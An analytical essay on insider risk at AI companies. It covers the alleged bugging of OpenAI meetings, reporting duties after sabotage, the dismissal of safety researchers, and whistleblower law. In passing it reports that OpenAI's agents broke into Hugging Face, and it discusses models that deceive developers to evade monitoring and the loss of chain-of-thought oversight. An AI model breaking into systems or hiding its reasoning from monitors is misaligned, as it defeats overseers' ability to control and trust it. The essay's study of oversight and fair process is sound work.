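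### The risk between discovery and arrest

For nine days OpenAI employed a man it suspected of bugging its executives. Until it suspended his network access, he could have copied or damaged whatever his account could reach. He could also have planted more recorders, and the one in his bag suggests he meant to. OpenAI could limit the risk from more recorders by searching other rooms and moving sensitive meetings elsewhere.

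The risk that Alfozan would leave the country was harder to control. When he looked behind the television and found the recorder gone, he had good reason to think somebody had discovered it. He had a flight booked for 12 October. If he had left on the 6th instead, OpenAI could not have stopped him, and the FBI could have done so only if it had enough evidence to arrest him.

Leaving a harmless copy of the recorder behind the television might have kept him from realising this. If he had then collected the copy, the camera would have filmed him holding it. But he would have discovered the substitution as soon as he tried to play a recording.

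Waiting would usually cost more in a sabotage case. Once OpenAI had removed the recorder, that device could do no more harm, but a saboteur who can still alter a training run may damage it every night. In the invented case of Petra, whose company rents 8,000 chips, nine days of computing time would cost

$$9 \times \$384{,}000 = \$3{,}456{,}000$$

and all of it might be wasted. The company should therefore take away the suspect's power to change the real run on the first day. If investigators want to see what she does next, engineers can leave her access to a smaller copy of the run that she believes is the real one.

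### What the FBI found

The FBI could search Alfozan's home and phone, which OpenAI had no power to do. Agents found electronic parts similar to the device, and photographs of another recorder and of television panels in other OpenAI rooms, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. Prosecutors say agents also found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. They accuse him of making AI transcripts of the recordings, sorting them by date, renaming them by content and uploading some to Dropbox, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

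The search also changed the apparent scale of the case. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* relays a Financial Times report that Alfozan had more than 160 hours of recordings and had captured dozens of meetings in three weeks of September. A device installed on 28 September and found on the 30th could have recorded for at most

$$3 \times 24 = 72 \text{ hours}$$

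so most of the recordings must have come from earlier dates or from other devices. If OpenAI had handled the matter alone, it might have concluded that it had caught the device after two days. A company that finds one tampered checkpoint should be equally slow to assume that it has found the first.

OpenAI said on 13 October that it had no indications "at this time" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Nothing reported since contradicts that, but the statement did not mention recorded conversations. In November, a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found trade secret material on Alfozan's computer.

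### Arrest, bail and the defence

Arresting Alfozan allowed the government to keep him in the country. Prosecutors say he had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their baby son. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports prosecutors' claim that the Saudi government first paid for the wife's and child's seats. After their original flight was cancelled, a member of the Saudi military allegedly booked them business-class seats to Qatar. The wife and child left the day after the arrest.

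His lawyers say that the military official is his wife's brother-in-law, and that his wife left because of a visa problem and plans to come back to support him. They also point out that Alfozan has lived in the United States for 15 years, became a permanent resident in 2020 and has applied for citizenship.

Other details of the trip are ambiguous. Alfozan was due to begin two months of parental leave in October, an ordinary time to take a new baby to see relatives, but that does not explain a one-way ticket. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family had urged him on WhatsApp to join an AI project in the kingdom. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, he agreed but said he would not leave until his stock vested. He had received a $2.2 million equity grant only 15 months earlier. If much of it had not yet vested, his message fits a temporary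 visit better than a permanent move, unless he had changed his mind.

At the hearing on 19 October, Judge Alex Tse found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not return to court. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered in writing to pay his bail and to refuse him travel documents, but the offer may have hurt his case. Bail works because the defendant or his friends stand to lose money, and Tse thought $1 million might mean little to someone with a government's financial support.

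In mid-November prosecutors acknowledged that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. The following week Tse ordered his release and told the court, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Alfozan has to put up $500,000 himself, and three old friends guarantee the rest. He must also wear a GPS monitor, obey a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California. In their 25 November motion to revoke his release, prosecutors argued that his Saudi contacts still give him a reason to flee, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His lawyer says he has followed every condition, Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging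 OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports.

The single charge is easier to prove than espionage because it also covers attempts, so prosecutors do not have to show that Alfozan heard anything valuable or passed it to anyone. In the Google case, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Linwei Ding's espionage convictions because he found too little evidence of intent to benefit China. Chhabria has also questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge.

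Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. If prosecutors are right that he transcribed the recordings and sorted them by content, he was interested in what was said as well as in the electronics. But an employee might have many reasons to want to know what his bosses were planning, and prosecutors have not shown that he collected the information for Saudi Arabia.

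### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI gave up some control over timing when it called the FBI. The company kept Alfozan on its staff until the FBI was ready, and it may have to supply witnesses and records for a trial that the defence wants to postpone. It cannot drop the charge if the case becomes inconvenient.

OpenAI also lost some privacy, including about its meetings with governments. Prosecutors did not name the company in the complaint, but the Justice Department put "OpenAI" in the headline of its press release. In later filings, prosecutors revealed that OpenAI executives had met government officials in the room around the time someone installed the recorder. They also disclosed a visit by Saudi officials on 9 September and Alfozan's interest in OpenAI's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company.

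The government also shaped the public account of the case. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the arrest showed why the United States had to win the race for superintelligence. Attorney General Todd Blanche described an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national" to steal sensitive communications. A company with Saudi partners might have chosen milder words, but it had no control over what the attorney general said. About five weeks later, prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence of espionage.

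OpenAI stated the allegation as a fact when it said it had identified "that a specific employee had planted" the device. It did not name the employee, but the Justice Department did so the same day. OpenAI could have been more careful and said that it had found a recorder and given the FBI evidence about who might have installed it.

Working with the FBI can also make it harder to use evidence from the company's own searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, but not by a private employer acting for itself. Once a company is working with the FBI, a defence lawyer can argue that security guards who opened a bag were acting as government agents, and ask the judge to exclude what they found. In the federal courts that cover California, judges consider whether the authorities knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant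 to help them. A company can protect itself by following a written search policy that was in force before the incident and by leaving more intrusive searches to agents with a warrant.

These drawbacks all seem acceptable in the OpenAI case, since the FBI found recordings that the company had no lawful way to reach. The decision to call the FBI would be harder if the only important evidence were on the company's own servers, as it often would be after sabotage. The main reasons to call would then be that the suspect might flee or harm his next employer.

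### When a company may stay silent

US law imposes no general duty to report a crime. So an employer that dismisses a saboteur and tells nobody has usually broken no criminal law, whatever its reasons.

The exception is active concealment. Someone who knows of a federal felony, fails to report it and takes a step to hide it commits a federal offence called misprision of felony, which carries up to three years in prison. If Petra's company calls her departure a resignation and says no more, it is probably safe. If it erases the logs so that investigators cannot find out what she did, it may be guilty of misprision and of the more serious offence of destroying evidence. Lying to FBI agents about what happened is a separate crime.

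California makes it a crime to take money in return for agreeing to conceal an offence or not to prosecute it. An employer may accept repayment from a saboteur in a private settlement, but its lawyers should make sure the agreement doesn't include a promise not to tell the police.

### When an AI company must report

Some AI companies also have reporting duties under newer laws aimed mainly at dangerous models. The table shows how these laws, and an older rule for companies listed on a US stock exchange, would apply if an employee sabotaged an unreleased model and nobody was hurt.

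| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | Would the sabotage qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the urgent case | Usually not |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Usually not |
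| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Possibly |
| US securities rules | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | Securities and Exchange Commission, in a public filing | Yes, if investors would consider it important |

Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident". That includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, but only if death or bodily injury results. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through conduct such as helping to make a biological weapon. A ruined training run would not count even if it cost $1 billion, because the damage would be to the model rather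 than caused by it.

One kind of sabotage might qualify even if nobody is injured. The California law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an insider secretly trained a model to do that, the developer would probably have to report the model's behaviour, even before it knew who was responsible.

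Large developers must also publish a plan for protecting unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers, including by their own staff. After serious sabotage, the state could ask whether the company had followed its plan, even if the company did not have to report the incident.

New York's legislature first passed a broader bill in 2025. It would have required a report of stolen weights or unauthorised access to them if the incident clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. Later amendments largely replaced this with California's approach, though New York kept its shorter deadline.

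The EU rules could cover more incidents. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Its definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a reporting deadline for each type of harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Its examples of a breach include cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. An engineer's deliberate deletion of the weights could also count, though the code does not mention such a case.

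It is less certain whether the EU duty covers an unreleased model. The AI Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. But the European Commission considers a general-purpose model's life to begin with its main training run, and expects developers of the riskiest models to manage the risks from then on. A company that plans to sell the model in Europe would be wise to ask the AI Office early whether the duty applies, since the five days would pass quickly.

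For listed companies such as Google's parent Alphabet, the securities rules may matter most. They cover any unauthorised event on a company's systems that endangers the integrity or availability of its information, which describes sabotage well. A company can delay its filing under these rules only if the attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety. An ordinary FBI request for more time is not enough. A listed company that calls the FBI about a major loss should therefore mention the filing deadline in the first conversation.

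None of these AI laws appears to have required OpenAI to report the recorder, since nobody has said that Alfozan touched a model. The laws also don't deal well with the kind of case suggested by the 2024 allegations at ByteDance, in which an employee quietly wastes months of training. In California, a developer could lose tens of millions of dollars that way without having to report it to the state's emergency office.

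## Dismissed researchers and the line between sabotage and dissent, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI dismissed two researchers in April 2024 over an alleged leak and three more around 1 October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has accused any of the five of sabotage. But in 2026 the company used measures it would also use against a suspected saboteur, including questioning by security staff, inspection of personal phones and sudden dismissal. At least four of the five had criticised how OpenAI handled security or safety.

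Critics are easy to suspect of sabotage. Most of the saboteurs in the 2005 study had a grievance, and a safety researcher who thinks her employer is building something dangerous has a serious one. She often has wide access to its models too. Managers may also use the word "sabotage" too broadly, as Elon Musk did when he applied it to a leaker at Tesla.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems more intelligent than themselves. After an internal investigation, OpenAI dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. It was not clear at the time what they had allegedly leaked.

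In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights and research secrets. By his account, he sent the memo to some board members after a serious security incident, and the company gave him a formal warning for it. He said that when OpenAI later dismissed him, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

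He says the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document that he had shown to three outside researchers, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* also notes. *OpenAI #8*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, relays the researcher's claim that such discussions were normal at the company and that several dozen former colleagues confirmed this. OpenAI has said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

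The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI could have treated the document as the offence and the memo as a reason for harsher punishment. That would still be a bad policy, because staff who expect to be punished for reporting weak security to the board will stop reporting it, and weak security makes both sabotage and spying easier.

In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for better whistleblower protections, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

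### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni wanted to preserve the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, because people can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, when METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Wang had signed a petition to slow the development of the most advanced models. According to The Standard, Korbak posted on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

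The inquiry began after a leak to the news site The Information, which reported on 1 September that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. OpenAI's security team questioned the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators suspected an outside researcher, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, of the leak. They found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The outside researcher denies leaking anything confidential.

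OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 1 October and said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It defended the dismissals at more length on 9 October in a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the company as finding a "pattern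 of misconduct".

This is a coherent case for dismissal if the facts support it. A company whose designs had apparently leaked found employees talking to a man it suspected, on an app it had not approved, with messages set to disappear. The company could reasonably object to that even if the employees meant well and no secret reached a reporter.

Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He says the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him which statements were at issue or when he had made them, and he got nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

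Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any. He had sent an outside researcher a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, but says he first removed company secrets and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal.

Wang says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email inbox. According to Financial Express, she replied that the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT did not act, and her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive immediately, and asked IT again to remove the access.

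If Wang is right, revoking access promptly would have protected her as well as the executive. Her account also raises a practical problem, because staff who see a colleague apparently dismissed over an error she reported will report fewer errors themselves, including those that could explain a damaged training run.

### What outsiders cannot verify

Nobody outside OpenAI can check what information Korbak, Wang and Balesni shared, whether a manager had approved it, or which rules they allegedly broke. UA.News reports in *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling* that OpenAI did not directly answer questions about the policies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny being the source of the leak to The Information, but outsiders cannot check that either.

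The right records should easily settle some of the disputed facts. Wang's requests to IT would have dates, and Balesni's authorisation may be in a message, though an oral approval would be harder to prove. It is less clear what would settle OpenAI's complaint against Wang, because a spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If nine in ten leakers and six in ten honest researchers use it, finding it on somebody's phone would raise the probability that they leaked from 5 per cent to about 7 per cent. Using the setting may still break a company rule, and switching it on after a legal hold would be much more serious.

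The researchers' criticism doesn't establish the company's motive either. It gave OpenAI a possible reason to want them gone, but anyone who thought the public needed to know about a dangerous design would also have a possible reason to leak it. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. That record is a reason to be sceptical of OpenAI's account, but it isn't evidence of what these three people did.

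A better test would be to compare the dismissed researchers with any colleagues who also used Signal with outside researchers. If those colleagues kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference. If it also dismissed people with no history of criticism, the claim that the stated reason was a pretext would be much weaker. Only OpenAI has the records for that comparison.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on 29 October, asking among other things what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They asked for answers by 13 November, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI replied. The researchers do not appear to have sued, so no court has tested either account.

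On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon such work, but it did not. They still object that the assessors have much less access than the "employee level" chief executive Sam Altman had promised, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the assessors, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Employees who fear their managers are still unlikely to use a channel that starts by notifying the company.

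Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, treats the dismissals as a sign that self-policing is risky. Both arguments hold even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, since the public has no way to find out whether it did.

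### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing employees who report danger, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That would probably include the three researchers but leaves out most engineers. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the statute's rules.

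A researcher in a safety role can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, which it could hardly do without giving its reasons.

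SB 53's list of recipients does not include METR or other outside safety groups, so the law probably does not protect Korbak's and Balesni's conversations with outsiders. It might protect their warnings inside OpenAI, but they would have to show that those warnings described a specific danger, and a general worry about where model design is heading may not be enough. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a public body or a manager, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

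The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law, gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers trade secrets disclosed in a court document filed under seal. The immunity protects an employee from liability under trade secret law but not from dismissal, and it does not excuse conduct that is otherwise illegal, such as accessing files without authorisation.

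The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by barring retaliation against employees and contractors who report certain AI dangers or breaches of federal law, whether to the authorities or inside the company. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign power steal AI technology, the subject of Aschenbrenner's memo. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it has a companion in the House. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

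The table applies the two laws now in force to a hypothetical safety researcher who believes a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon.

| What she does | Protection from retaliation under SB 53 | Trade-secret immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a manager with authority over her | Yes, if her belief is reasonable | Not needed if the manager may see the secret |
| Tells the state attorney general | Yes, if her belief is reasonable | Yes, if she does so in confidence and only to report a suspected violation of law |
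| Tells an outside safety group | Probably not | No |
| Tells a reporter | No | No |
| Deletes the model's checkpoints | No | No |

### Why none of these laws protects damage

The researcher in the last row may be as sincere as the one in the first, and she may be right about the model. But if she reports her concern, somebody who can check the evidence and hear the other side makes the decision, and if she is wrong, the company has mostly lost some time. If she deletes the checkpoints, she makes the decision alone, and a mistake may be impossible to undo. She may also have destroyed the evidence that the model was dangerous.

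The strongest reply is that reporting may be too slow, or that its recipients may ignore the report. According to the House Democrats' letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast. US criminal law recognises a narrow defence of necessity. The defendant normally has to show that she was preventing imminent harm, that her act would prevent it and that she had no legal alternative. An employee who could have called the attorney general will struggle to meet the last requirement, and harm that a future model might do will rarely count as imminent.

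Some acts fall between a report and a deletion and are harder to classify. An engineer who refuses to start a training run and says why is dissenting, even if the delay costs millions. Her employer may be able to dismiss her, but she has damaged nothing. If she instead agrees to start the run and secretly gives it bad data, she is committing sabotage. Leaking a design to a reporter is neither refusal nor sabotage under the definitions used here, though it may break a contract or a law. Investigators should therefore establish what a person changed or destroyed before asking about her opinion of the company.

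### Safeguards for an accused employee

A fair inquiry has to reach the right conclusion whether the critic is guilty or innocent. Suppose that Petra, the engineer suspected of spoiling a training run in the invented case, had sent the board a memo two weeks earlier urging it not to release the model. The memo would give the company more reason to suspect her, but it would also give her more reason to distrust the company's motives.

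Written grounds for a dismissal would help both the company and the researcher. In one page, the company could tell her that a service account she set up had changed the data settings on four nights without approval, and that each change damaged the run. She might reply that the job has been misfiring since an update and point to the report she filed about it. If the company says only that it no longer trusts her, she has nothing to answer. Before giving her the page, the company should copy its records and remove her ability to change the run. At OpenAI, a week passed between the phone inspections and the dismissals, which was long enough to write such a page.

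An institution needs clear rules before it can state clear grounds for dismissal. Korbak wants OpenAI to say how staff may deal with outside auditors. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in October 2026, employees are told to share information except in listed categories such as model architectures. That rule is specific enough for employees to follow and for investigators to check whether they did.

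The investigator should be outside the reporting line of anyone the memo criticised. A security department may not be independent of the research managers, because both usually answer to the same chief executive. An outside law firm is better if independent directors choose it and receive its report, though it still works for the company that pays it. The firm will also need help from an engineer on another team, because a lawyer reading the code cannot tell a bad idea from sabotage.

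Suspending a suspect on full pay before any judgement, as biology laboratories do, is cheap by comparison with a training run. If three researchers each cost $1 million a year, suspending them for four weeks costs

$$3 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 \times \tfrac{4}{52} \approx \$231{,}000$$

which is less than one day of computing time on Petra's run. The greater danger is that a company will suspend a critic just before a release and reinstate her just after it. A fixed end date would limit that, and so would letting her finish any safety report she had begun.

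A suspended researcher usually loses access to her email and chat history, which may contain the approval that would clear her. The company should preserve these records and let her ask the investigator to search for particular messages. She also needs a way to report danger without a company login, such as a phone line to an outside firm or a board member, because she can no longer reach an anonymous reporting page on the internal network.

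An appeal should go to people who took no part in the decision. They can help Petra without restoring her access. A company that no longer trusts her with a training run could still pay her, correct her record or withdraw an accusation. Without those options, a panel that doubts the evidence may uphold the dismissal because it is afraid to restore her access.

None of this should delay urgent steps, such as closing someone's accounts while they are deleting checkpoints. In OpenAI's case, the alleged harm was disclosure, and dismissing people a few days sooner could not have reversed it. The company could have restricted their access while giving them a chance to respond.

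### When reasons reveal methods

Security staff rightly object that giving detailed reasons for a dismissal teaches the next insider how to escape detection. If a company writes in a dismissal letter that an alert fires whenever someone changes more than 1,000 training examples at once, a later saboteur will change 900. Some accusations also depend on an informant whose name the company has promised to protect.

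The company can usually state the charge without revealing how it detected the change. It can tell Petra which setting was changed, when, and from which account. A 1995 executive order takes much the same approach to US government staff who lose access to classified information. They receive a written explanation as detailed as national security permits, a chance to reply, and an appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. An agency head can withhold these steps when they would damage national security. An AI company's secrets are seldom more sensitive than the government's, so it would have difficulty arguing that it can't give any written explanation.

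Telling an accused researcher what the evidence against her is can reveal how the company traces leaks. Suppose a company sends 20 researchers slightly different versions of a memo, and a newspaper prints the version that went to one of them. If the company tells her which sentence identified her, the method will no longer be secret. If it doesn't, she won't know to mention that she left her copy on a printer or forwarded it to a colleague. An independent reviewer can learn the method in confidence and raise those possibilities with the investigators. But the reviewer knows less than she does about what happened to her copy, and may not think to ask about the printer.

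Legal risk is a better reason to withhold an accusation from the public than from the person accused. A company that publishes its accusations may face a defamation suit, and OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That explains why it would not tell reporters which policy it accused Korbak of breaking, but a confidential letter to him would not have carried the same risk.
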